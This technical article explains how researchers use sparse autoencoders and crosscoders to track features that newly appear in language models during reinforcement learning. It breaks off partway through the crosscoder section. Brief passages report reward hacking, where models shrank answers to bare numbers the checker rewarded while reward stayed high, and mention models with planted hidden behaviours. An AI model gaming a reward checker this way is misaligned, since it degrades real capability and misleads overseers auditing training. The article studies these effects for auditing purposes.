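# Identifying features newly acquired during reinforcement learning of language models

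## Reinforcement learning, sparse autoencoders and three meanings of a "new" feature

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-graded answers more probable. This usually improves accuracy on mathematics and programming problems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, examine what changes inside the network. They describe its activity in terms of features, which are directions in its activations that ideally each represent one recognisable thing, such as a line break in a worked solution or the idea of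 equality. Since 2025, several groups have tracked features through reinforcement learning runs to see which appear, grow or fade.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only draws out those the base model already had. This is hard to settle partly because "new" can describe quite different changes in a network.

### Learning from a checker

Most work on feature change concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program that checks answers replaces a learned model of human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, introduced the name.

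Suppose a model is asked how much Tim pays for three dozen eggs at 50 cents each. It writes eight solutions, and a program compares the final number in each with the stored answer, 18. A match gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, regardless of the working. This rule can fail even on a problem this simple. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of small open models trained on mathematics problems of varying difficulty, lists this problem among its harmful training examples because the model switches between writing 18 and 18.00.

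To turn the eight rewards into a training signal, researchers commonly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO grades each solution against the others in its group. The result is the solution's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of the eight solutions are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right solution gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Dividing by seven instead of eight when calculating the variance, which is also common, gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, the group's size and the diversity of its rewards among the things that affect the estimate.

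A correct solution's advantage is larger when fewer solutions in the group are correct. If a fraction *p* of the group is correct, each correct solution has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so a single correct solution among eight gets +2.65, while each of seven gets only +0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise notes that the hardest problems, where only a few attempts succeed, can give a strong signal. If all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero.

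GRPO then assigns each token the advantage of the whole solution. It raises the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in solutions with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model. *FIPO* (2026) criticizes this method for giving every step the same credit, regardless of how much it contributed to the answer. In the egg problem, the multiplication, a stray remark and the closing formula of a correct solution would all receive +1.73. A feature that fires on any of them could grow during training, so growth alone does not show that a feature helps solve problems.

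### The residual stream and checkpoints

Inside the model, each token has a vector of numbers that passes through the layers in order. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector at a given depth is therefore a running sum of what the earlier layers contributed, and researchers call it the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 28 layers and a vector of 1,536 numbers for each token.

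Researchers must choose which layer to study. Du and colleagues mainly used layer 27, close to the output, where the vector already strongly influences the next token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose a layer five sixths of the way through models of the GPT-4 family because they expected it to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

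The other raw material is a series of checkpoints, copies of the model's weights saved at successive steps of training. Developers can use them to choose which version of a model to release. The *Tulu 3* team evaluated its 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and released a checkpoint from before the final step because it did best on two chosen tests. Researchers can use checkpoints to track how features change during training, instead of only comparing the model before and after. Du and colleagues followed 13 checkpoints, one every 50 steps from the base model at step 0 to step 600.

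### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in the residual stream seldom stands for one thing. Networks appear to represent many more concepts than they have coordinates, by giving each concept a direction of its own and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the overlap. In the baseline form that Gao and colleagues describe, it has an encoder and a decoder:

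$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here *x* is the activation vector. The encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. The output *z* has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, usually many more entries than *x* has. The decoder then rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of the columns of its own matrix. Column *f* is the direction of feature *f*, and *z*<sub>f</sub> is its weight. A feature fires on a token when its entry in *z* is above zero.

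Training adjusts both matrices to minimise a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes the sum of the entries in *z*, which drives most of them to zero. It also shrinks the entries that remain, which makes it harder to measure how active a feature is.

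Gao and colleagues therefore used a TopK rule. The encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

With *k* = 2, the values 3.1, 0.2, 1.7 and 0.9 become 3.1, 0, 1.7 and 0. Because the rule fixes the number of active features, training needs no penalty and uses only the reconstruction loss. The main dictionary of Du and colleagues has 12,288 features and *k* = 32, so one feature in 384 is active on any given vector.

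TopK keeps only the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. A feature can fall to zero because other activations have grown, even if the residual stream contains as much of its direction as before, and it can rise from zero because other activations have shrunk. A curve that rises from zero during training therefore needs further checking before it is interpreted as a new feature.

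Dictionaries are also incomplete, so the model may still use a direction that is missing from one. Some features die, meaning they stop firing altogether, during SAE training. Gao and colleagues found up to 90 per cent of features dead without countermeasures, and 7 per cent dead with them in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features. Reconstruction also loses information. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with that dictionary's reconstructions, prediction worsened to the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The much smaller dictionary of Du and colleagues leaves slightly more than half of the variance in the activations unexplained.

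### Reading a feature and intervening on it

An SAE's features are numbered directions without names. To interpret a feature, researchers usually start by collecting its top-activating contexts, the passages on which it activates most strongly, and looking for what they share.

The logit lens interprets a feature from its direction, the decoder column. Researchers pass this column through the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for the next token, and list the tokens whose scores rise most. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, one feature promotes "same", "identical" and "equal", which suggests that it relates to equality.

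For large dictionaries, researchers label features automatically. They give a second language model the passages where a feature fires most strongly, have it write a description, and score that description by how well it predicts where the feature fires. A description can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which a feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a label covering every instance of "stop" scored well. Researchers testing whether training produced a "self-checking" feature could make the same mistake by giving that label to a feature that only tracks a narrow habit of phrasing.

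All three readings are correlational. To learn what a feature does, researchers change it and watch the output. Steering adds its direction to the residual stream at a chosen strength α:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}[:,f]$$

If the model then behaves as the label predicts, the feature is sufficient for at least some of that behaviour. The result depends on the steering strength. When Du and colleagues steered a set of features into the base model, accuracy peaked at a strength of 10 and fell to almost zero at 20. Ablation instead subtracts the feature's contribution, *z*<sub>f</sub> times its direction, from the activations. If this reduces performance more than removing other features of similar size does, the model needed the feature.

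### What "new" can mean

Suppose a feature fires when a model goes back to check an earlier step in its solution, and that it fires often after reinforcement learning. This could have come about in three different ways.

A step-checking feature found after reinforcement learning can be "new" in three senses. Its direction was absent if the base model had no such direction and training built it. The direction was dormant if the base model used it elsewhere, perhaps when processing a referee's comments on a proof, but hardly ever in its own answers to school problems, and training changed when it fires. The feature is reinforced if the base model already checked its steps now and then in those answers and training made it do so more often.

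A reinforced feature is the easiest to recognise, because it is already clearly active in the base model on the same kind of problem. The two models must be compared on the same text. A trained model writes differently from its base model, so a feature for checking could fire more often only because the text contains more checking. Du and colleagues avoid this in their main measurements by taking activations at the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every checkpoint.

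Activity near zero in the base model rules out reinforcement, so the direction was either dormant or absent. To tell which, researchers must look for it in other settings. They can run the base model on other kinds of text, feed it the trained model's solutions, or sample many answers and inspect the rare successes. If the direction fired clearly and repeatedly with the same meaning in any of these tests, that would show it was dormant. Steering can add support. If adding the direction to the base model produces coherent checking, the later layers already respond to it in the right way.

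Evidence that a direction is absent from the base model is weaker, because it consists of searches that found nothing. It also depends on which activations the SAE was trained on. An SAE trained only on the base model's activations would not have learned a direction that arose later, so it would miss that direction or spread it across existing features. An SAE trained on the final model may assign one feature to a direction that the base model expressed as a mixture of two others, and whether to call that direction new is then partly a matter of convention.

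*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a group of 13 features as reasoning behaviours that RLVR "appears to construct from scratch", because the features were inactive at the early checkpoints. That inactivity is a reason to reject simple reinforcement on the problems measured. However, it does not establish that RLVR constructed the features, because a direction that already existed but was dormant would have produced the same curves.

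There are general reasons to expect dormant and reinforced features to be common. GRPO can reward only what the current model has written, so a behaviour must appear at least once before training can reinforce it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) summarises earlier research as finding that fine-tuning mostly modulates existing capabilities. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly hypothesises that reasoning models learn when to use mechanisms the base model already has. But hundreds of updates, each starting from an already altered model, could in principle lead to answers that the base model would almost never write.

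A model's behaviour can partly show whether a feature is new. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that the trained model solved but the base model failed when it always chose its most probable next token. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each. This is evidence against the idea that these gains required something the base model wholly lacked. It does not identify the features involved, because the base model may have reached its rare successes in a different way. Identifying them requires comparing the models' internals, either with one SAE across checkpoints or with crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary for several models at once.

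### Why auditors need the distinction

An auditor wants to know what training added to a model. This is difficult because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In RLVR, developers specify little more than a set of problems and a program that checks final answers.

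If a worrying feature is reinforced, the auditor can study it in the base model and then measure how much stronger it has become. If it was dormant, reverting to the base model would not remove it, and a different prompt might activate it without any reinforcement learning. If it was absent, a catalogue of the base model's features will not include it, so the auditor needs a dictionary that covers the trained model's activations and would first look for the cause in the rewards and training problems.

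In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, a model trained on a single geometry problem quickly picked up an unwanted habit of giving bare answers. The checker had rewarded a response of "40" with no argument. Within 58 steps, the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent. The model must have produced a bare answer at least once before GRPO could reward it, so the behaviour was not entirely new. Response length cannot show whether the features behind the habit were dormant or already in regular use.

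Du and colleagues found a similar shortcut in one heavily trained run, where answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The same checkpoints still produced solutions of normal length on problems from outside the training set, so an auditor who measured features only on those problems could have missed the shortcut.

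## Following one feature across checkpoints with sparse autoencoders

Before researchers can report that a feature rose from near zero, they have to know that they measured the same feature at every checkpoint. Features in an SAE have only numbers to identify them, and the numbering depends on the SAE's random initial weights. Feature 500 in one SAE therefore has no connection to feature 500 in another, even if both were trained on the same activations.

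If two dictionaries held the same directions in a different order, researchers could simply renumber one of them. Often the directions themselves differ.

### SAEs that start from different random seeds

To test this, researchers train an SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and compare the two decoders. For each direction in one dictionary, they find the closest direction in the other, take the cosine similarity of the pair, and average over all directions. Identical dictionaries score 1, but even unrelated dictionaries score well above 0, because among thousands of random directions one will usually lie fairly close by chance. The score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from random dictionaries.

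Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tracked this score while training SAEs on a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). By then, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. For TopK SAEs, the similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random score. Liu found the same gap in timing in Pythia, a family of small open models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when SAEs are trained with limited computing power on a fixed set of saved activations, their similarity across seeds can stay within 1.5 per cent of the random baseline even when reconstruction seems to have stopped improving.

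Different sets of directions can reconstruct the same vectors about equally well, so a low reconstruction loss does not show that another training run would find the same features. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for checking a step, while another has separate features for checking arithmetic and rereading the question.

The features found also depend on the type of SAE. Du and colleagues trained five types on the same pool of activations and compared the directions that reinforcement learning had amplified most. Directions from the sparse types, including TopK, had a cosine similarity of about 0.30 with one another, compared with 0.05 for random directions. This is still loose agreement, equivalent to an angle of about 73 degrees. Two denser types, with more than 5,000 features active at once, agreed with each other at 0.81 but hardly at all with the sparse types. Du and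 colleagues therefore limit their claims about the exact identity of features to the sparse types.

Researchers have followed features across checkpoints in four ways. They match features between separately trained SAEs, initialize each checkpoint's SAE from the previous one, apply an SAE trained on the final model to every checkpoint, or train a single SAE on all checkpoints together.

### Matching features between separate SAEs

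In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) matched features by when they fire. They studied pretraining, not reinforcement learning, but their procedure would work on any series of checkpoints. They took seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, from step 0 to step 143,000, and trained a separate TopK SAE with *k* = 32 at each of four layers.

They then ran consecutive checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens and recorded how strongly every feature fired on each token. For feature *u* at checkpoint *t* and feature *v* at the next checkpoint *t′*, they computed the correlation between the two records:

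$$r(u,v) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_u,\, a_v)}{\mathrm{sd}(a_u)\;\mathrm{sd}(a_v)}$$

Here *a*<sub>u</sub> and *a*<sub>v</sub> are the two records, cov is their covariance and sd is the standard deviation of each. Two features that rise and fall together on the same tokens have a correlation near 1, even if their numbers or directions differ.

An old feature may correlate with several new ones, so researchers need a rule for pairing them. Stecher and colleagues used the Hungarian assignment, an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose old feature A correlates at 0.9 with new feature X and 0.8 with new feature Y, while old feature B correlates at 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. Pairing A with X would leave B with Y, for a total correlation of 1.0. The Hungarian assignment instead pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.6.

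Several rules turn the pairing into a history:

- A pair counts as a match only if its correlation is at least 0.5.
- A feature is alive at a checkpoint if its activation exceeds 10⁻⁶ on at least 0.5 per cent of the tokens, which is 100 of the 20,000.
- A matched feature is stable. An unmatched feature that is newly alive has been born, and an unmatched feature that is no longer alive has died.
- An unbroken series of matches from a birth onwards forms a lineage, which the researchers treat as one feature.

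In the example, matching A with its best partner would have left B and Y as a pair with a correlation of 0.1, well below the threshold. Under the rules, that would have counted as a death and a birth, which the Hungarian assignment avoids.

Stecher and colleagues matched features by firing pattern because matching by decoder direction would probably have broken many of the lineages. In each model, they picked out about 50 long-lived features whose firing patterns already resembled the final ones by step 1,000. The decoder directions of these features started out almost unrelated to the final ones and kept turning for most of training. Putting the directions from step 1,000 back into the final SAEs of the smaller model raised its prediction loss by 0.96 nats, compared with 0.90 nats for removing the features altogether.

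In a reinforcement learning run, this method would count a step-checking feature as new if it had no match at earlier checkpoints, became active partway through, and continued to be matched until the end. Because each checkpoint has its own dictionary, the method can find a direction that no earlier dictionary contained, but a change in the dictionary can also look like a change in the model.

Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE for 4,000 steps on batches of 64 vectors, or 256,000 vectors in all. For the smaller model, each dictionary had roughly 49,000 features. Liu's results suggest that after such short training, two SAEs could disagree about many features even on an unchanged model. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the work with other seeds and with longer SAE training, the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12 per cent across seeds. The count therefore seems fairly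 stable, but this does not show how many births are false. A more direct check would be to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint with different seeds and apply the same rules, because every birth would then be an error.

A feature can also count as alive because it helps the SAE reconstruct activations, even when the model has learned nothing. At step 0, when the smaller model's weights were still random, its four SAEs had a total of 3,327 alive features, compared with 2,408 at the end of training.

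The threshold can also exclude features that matter. A feature that fires once in every 300-token solution would fire about 67 times in 20,000 tokens, too rarely to count as alive. Tracking features across many checkpoints is also error-prone, because a single failed match splits a feature's lineage, making the old feature seem to vanish and a new one seem to appear. If a persisting feature has a 95 per cent chance of being matched at each transition, its lineage has only a 54 per cent chance of staying intact through the 12 transitions between 13 checkpoints.

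An SAE can also fail for a whole layer. In the last layer of the smaller Pythia model, the number of live features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, although the model's loss kept improving. Ten times as much SAE training barely changed the count. Stecher and colleagues found that the layer's activations had become concentrated in about 13 effective dimensions by the end, which a TopK SAE with 32 active features could not describe well. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt prediction more than replacing them with their average. Most of the recorded deaths in that layer are therefore evidence that the SAE stopped describing the model, and provide little evidence about which concepts the model lost. Before counting feature births and deaths, researchers need to check reconstruction at every checkpoint, especially in layers near the output, which are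 often examined in studies of reinforcement learning.

### Starting each SAE from the last

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (December 2024), Xu, Huang and colleagues introduced SAE-Track, which avoids having to match features between SAEs. They trained a randomly initialized SAE on the first checkpoint's activations, then started each later SAE from the previous one's weights and trained it on the next checkpoint's activations. A feature keeps its number throughout the chain, so researchers can follow feature 500 by looking at number 500 in each SAE.

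This relies on the model changing only slightly between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues give a bound for a single step of plain gradient descent:

$$\lVert x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)} \rVert \le \eta L G$$

*η* is the learning rate, *G* is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and *L* limits how fast the activations can change as the weights change. With a small learning rate, the activations move only a little, so the old dictionary is a good place to start. But the bound applies to one update, and the possible movement adds up over the hundreds of updates between two saved checkpoints. Reinforcement learning fits the assumption of a small learning rate better than pretraining, since its learning rates are usually tiny. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for its smallest model.

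Training the chain also takes little compute. Each SAE after the first needed less than a twentieth of the training steps. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found a similar saving when moving an SAE from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. Fine-tuning the SAE on 5 million activations made it competitive with one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens of chat data.

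Xu and colleagues applied the chain to pretraining checkpoints, mainly those of the larger Pythia model that Stecher and colleagues later studied. They manually sorted the histories of 256 randomly chosen features into three patterns. Some features kept their meaning throughout. Others began as noise and gradually settled on related tokens, which they call grouping. A third set shifted from one meaning to another.

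In this scheme, grouping features are the closest to newly acquired ones. The step-checking feature would be new if it fired on unrelated text at first and later on passages where the model checks its work. Shifting causes a problem because the same feature number can stand for different things at different checkpoints. Suppose feature 500 fires on the word "century" at first and on step-checking at the end. A researcher who named it only from the final SAE would wrongly conclude that a step-checking feature was active from the start, and would class a new feature as a reinforced one.

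Du and colleagues object that a chain is poorly suited to finding new features because each dictionary inherits its directions from the last. The inherited dictionary already reconstructs most of the activations, so a short round of training is unlikely to reorganise it much. A direction that the model has just acquired must take over an existing feature number. It is unlikely to take over one that has stopped firing, because an SAE feature that never fires receives no training signal from the reconstruction loss and tends to stay dead. The new direction may instead be spread over several old features.

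Xu and colleagues also compared each decoder direction with its final position and found that directions kept moving after the features' meanings had settled. Their additional experiments indicate that the eventual convergence comes from the model, not the chain. This leaves open how much of the movement at any one step comes from the model and how much from retraining the SAE.

### Measuring the movement that retraining causes

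The null-step control measures the second part. In an ordinary step of the chain, researchers retrain the base model's SAE on activations from the next checkpoint. In a null step, they retrain the same SAE with the same recipe, but on activations from the base model itself. Since the model hasn't changed, any change in the features comes from retraining.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* is a public release of the data, code and SAEs behind *Retraining Is the Confound*, an anonymous paper under review. It covers five fine-tuning runs of one small model. One run used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The other four used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm on which GRPO builds. In one PPO run, the researchers shuffled the labels so that the reward no longer depended on whether an answer was right. The model still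 changes in that run, so the run provides a separate check on whether a feature's movement is related to learning to answer correctly.

The researchers built chains at four layers, 112 SAEs in all. For each layer they also ran a standard null step, which retrains the SAE while the model stays the same, and repeated it with 11 or 12 other seeds (the release gives both numbers). Because small movements can build up, they added null chains of seven steps, with three seeds for each layer.

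At layer 18, with JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has its own learned firing threshold, the release gives a "raw share" of 95.1 per cent. Correcting for features that had stopped firing, and so could not move, lowers this to 91.3 per cent. The accompanying notes do not define the share, but from the design it appears to be the part of the measured drift that retraining the SAEs alone reproduces. On that reading, if features turned by an average of 0.100 in the ordinary chain, on the scale used, they would have turned by about 0.095 with no change in the model.

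Such a result would mean that the size of a feature's movement reveals almost nothing about what fine-tuning did to it, though fine-tuning could still have changed the features. The direction of movement may be more informative. A real change in the model should move a feature in the same direction whichever seed the SAE uses, while random variation from retraining should move it in different directions. The release includes a test of this kind at layer 18, with four seeds for the real chain and four for the null chain.

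The evidence is narrow. The seeds vary only the SAE training, and every real chain follows the same saved checkpoints, so the release cannot show how much the results would differ in another fine-tuning run. At layer 23, none of the SAEs reconstructed the activations acceptably, and the researchers drew no conclusions from that layer. It would also be wrong to apply the 95 per cent figure to Xu and colleagues' pretraining results. A model changes far more during pretraining than during a short round of fine-tuning, so retraining should account for a smaller part of the drift.

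Stage-wise model diffing, a 2024 method described in the Transformer Circuits Thread (an online series of interpretability research), makes a similar comparison. Researchers fine-tune a dictionary on either the new training data or the fine-tuned model and track how its features change between stages. Fine-tuning the dictionary on the new data while keeping the original model shows how much the features change because the text is different. In tests on models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours, the method identified features linked to those behaviours. Separating the effect of the text from the effect of the model would be useful for reinforcement learning, since a trained model writes different text from its base model.

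### One SAE from the final checkpoint

Researchers can train one SAE, freeze it, and use it to encode every checkpoint, which avoids retraining. Each feature number then refers to the same direction at every checkpoint, and any change in a feature's activity on a given text comes from the model.

The sample-difficulty study took this approach, training a dictionary of 24,576 features on layer 16 of the model at step 58, the end of its main run, and using it to analyze 29 checkpoints from step 2 to step 58. The dictionary was a Temporal SAE, where "temporal" refers to the order of tokens in a text, not the order of checkpoints.

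An ordinary SAE handles each token separately. A Temporal SAE uses the fact that the topic or purpose of a passage usually lasts for many tokens, while details such as punctuation change from one token to the next. It divides its features into a high-level group, which should change slowly, and a low-level group, which may change quickly. The reconstruction loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = \lVert x_t - (W_{\mathrm{high}}\, z_t^{\mathrm{high}} + b) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - (W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z_t + b) \rVert_2^2$$

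Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the activation vector at token *t*. In the first term, the SAE reconstructs the vector from the high-level features alone, which forces them to capture as much of its content as possible. In the second term, the SAE uses all its features, so the low-level features can supply what is missing.

A contrastive term makes the high-level features change slowly. It takes a batch of *N* texts and compares the high-level features at one token, written *u*<sub>t</sub>, with those at the token before:

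$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(s(u_t^{(i)}, u_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(s(u_t^{(i)}, u_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

The function *s* is cosine similarity. The contrastive loss is low when a token's features resemble those of its neighbour in the same text more than those of tokens in other texts. With two texts, similarities of 0.9 to the neighbour and 0.1 to the token in the other text give a loss of 0.37. If both similarities were 0.9, the loss would be 0.69. Giving every token the same high-level features therefore doesn't reduce this loss. The full loss is the reconstruction loss plus the contrastive loss multiplied by a chosen weight.

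This design suits behaviour that lasts for a sentence or more, such as checking a step. The training data, not this design, determines which checkpoints the dictionary describes well, and here all of the data came from the final checkpoint.

This method counts a feature as new if its activity is near zero on the early checkpoints and clearly higher on the late ones. The study found its 13 emerging features by applying this idea to a score for activity on reasoning words. A dictionary trained on the final checkpoint is good at finding such features because anything the model uses regularly at the end has a fair chance of getting a direction. Features that training removed, or that appeared halfway and disappeared again, may have no direction. The study also used the same dictionary for models trained separately on easy, medium and hard problems. Because the dictionary came from a model trained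 on the full mixture, it could also lack a direction that only the hard problems produced.

A frozen direction can also make an old feature look new. Suppose the base model represents step-checking with a strength of 4, in a direction 60 degrees from the one it uses at the end of training. The component along the final direction is 4 × cos 60° = 2. If a feature needs a value of 2.5 to be among the largest on that token, the SAE records zero. Training then turns this direction until it is 20 degrees from the final one. The value rises to 4 × cos 20° = 3.8 and the feature appears, although the model represented step-checking just as strongly before.

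Xu et al. and Stecher et al. both saw directions turn while features kept their meaning or firing pattern. Their results come from pretraining, and the null-step control suggests that some of the turning may come from the SAEs. A run of 58 reinforcement learning steps probably turns directions much less. Still, a feature that rises from zero in a final-checkpoint dictionary could have existed earlier in a different direction. Researchers can look for signs of this by measuring how well the dictionary reconstructs activations at each checkpoint. If it does much worse on early checkpoints than on late ones, early zeros are weak evidence that a feature was absent.

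*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) made the opposite choice, using public SAEs trained only on the model before fine-tuning. It fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on four tasks and used these SAEs to analyze the results. It argues that because a frozen SAE cannot adapt, a change in its output must come from the model. The same is true of a dictionary frozen at the end, but the two leave out different things. An SAE from the starting model can show which existing features fine-tuning disturbed, but it has no direction for anything that arose later. Using both dictionaries on the same run would give a fuller account than either alone, but the researcher would then have to match features between them, and differences between random seeds make that matching uncertain.

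### One SAE from all checkpoints together

Fixed-SAE Track, the method of Du and colleagues, tries to give every checkpoint a say in the dictionary. The researchers collected activations from the base model and its 12 later checkpoints and put them into one pool. They then standardised every vector in the same way:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{s}$$

Here *μ* is the mean of the whole pool and *s* measures the typical size of its values. Using the same *μ* and *s* for every checkpoint preserves any overall shift in the activations, which standardising each checkpoint separately would remove. The researchers trained their 12,288-feature TopK SAE on the pool, then froze it, encoded each checkpoint again and recorded each feature's mean activation.

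In this scheme, a feature is new if its mean activation is near zero at step 0 and clearly above zero later. Because the dictionary is trained on activations pooled from the base model and later checkpoints, it can include directions that are absent from the base model as well as directions that training suppressed. It can therefore cover more features than an SAE trained on only the first or last checkpoint.

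The weakness of this method is that a direction found in few checkpoints has few examples in the pool. Suppose a feature appears only at the last of the 13 checkpoints and fires on 2 per cent of the prompts. It is then present in one of every 650 vectors in the pool, compared with one of every 50 if the pool came from the last checkpoint alone. Training reduces the SAE's average loss more by improving common directions, so the SAE may never represent the rare one with its own number. A feature that arises early in the run is much less likely to be missed, because most checkpoints contain it. Researchers who care most about late features could draw more vectors from the late checkpoints, but the SAE would then describe the early features less well.

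If a feature's direction turns far enough during training, the pooled dictionary may learn the old and new directions as separate features. The number for the old direction then falls while the number for the new one rises, which looks like one feature being suppressed and another being acquired. Before calling a rising feature new, researchers can check whether a falling feature has a similar direction and fires on the same kind of text.

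The pool also contains only vectors from the last token of each prompt. A step-checking feature would normally fire in the middle of a solution, so the SAE has little opportunity to learn it from this pool. To interpret their features, the researchers applied the same dictionary to tokens that the model had generated. Those activations may differ in kind from the ones the SAE trained on, and the dictionary could lack directions that matter only during a solution.

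Du and colleagues offer two signs that the dictionary works equally well throughout the run. The more useful one is that the share of variance left unexplained rises only slightly, from 0.521 to 0.539, so the dictionary describes the final model almost as well as the base model. A rare new direction could still be hidden in the unexplained part. The other sign is that the number of active features stays at 32, which the TopK rule guarantees however well the dictionary fits.

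A direct test would be to give a model a feature it is known to have lacked and see whether the method finds it. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark for this, with features known by construction, but their paper gives no results from it. We therefore do not know how often Fixed-SAE Track would miss a truly new feature.

Neither kind of frozen dictionary needs a null step, because nobody retrains the SAE between checkpoints. Both still depend on the SAE's random seed, and another seed might produce a dictionary without the step-checking feature, or with two versions of it. Researchers can test this by repeating the analysis with several dictionaries trained from different seeds and keeping the features that reappear with the same firing pattern and the same rise across checkpoints.

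| Method | How a feature keeps its identity | What counts as new | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs with matching (Stecher and colleagues) | Its firing pattern correlates at 0.5 or more with its partner at the next checkpoint | An unmatched feature that comes alive and stays matched afterwards | Misses features that fire on under 0.5 per cent of tokens; differences between SAEs and failed matches look like births |
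| A chain of SAEs (Xu and colleagues) | It keeps its number as each SAE starts from the last | A number that fires on unrelated text at first and later settles on one meaning | May spread a new direction over old features; a number can change its meaning; retraining moves the directions |
| One SAE from the final checkpoint (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*) | It has one frozen direction | Activity near zero early and clearly higher at the end | Misses features that disappear before the end; an old feature that turns can look new |
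| One SAE from all checkpoints (Du and colleagues) | It has one frozen direction | Activity near zero in the base model and clearly higher later | May give no direction to a feature present in few checkpoints; a feature that turns can look like two |

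## Comparing models before and after training with crosscoders

A frozen dictionary gives each feature one direction for the whole training run, so an old feature can look new if its direction changes. A crosscoder allows for this change by giving each feature a separate direction in each model. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method and described its results as preliminary. Model diffing means comparing the internals of two models, usually the same model before and after some stage of training.

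### One set of activations, two sets of directions

Researchers run both models on the same text, which gives two activation vectors for every token, *a*<sup>(B)</sup> from the base model and *a*<sup>(T)</sup> from the trained one. The encoder combines them into a single list of feature activations:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(B)} a^{(B)}(x) + W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(T)} a^{(T)}(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

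Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's vector from the shared list:

$$\hat{a}^{(i)}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)} f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)}, \qquad i \in \{B, T\}$$

Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \lVert a^{(i)} - \hat{a}^{(i)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k(x) \sum_{i} \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},k}^{(i)} \rVert$$

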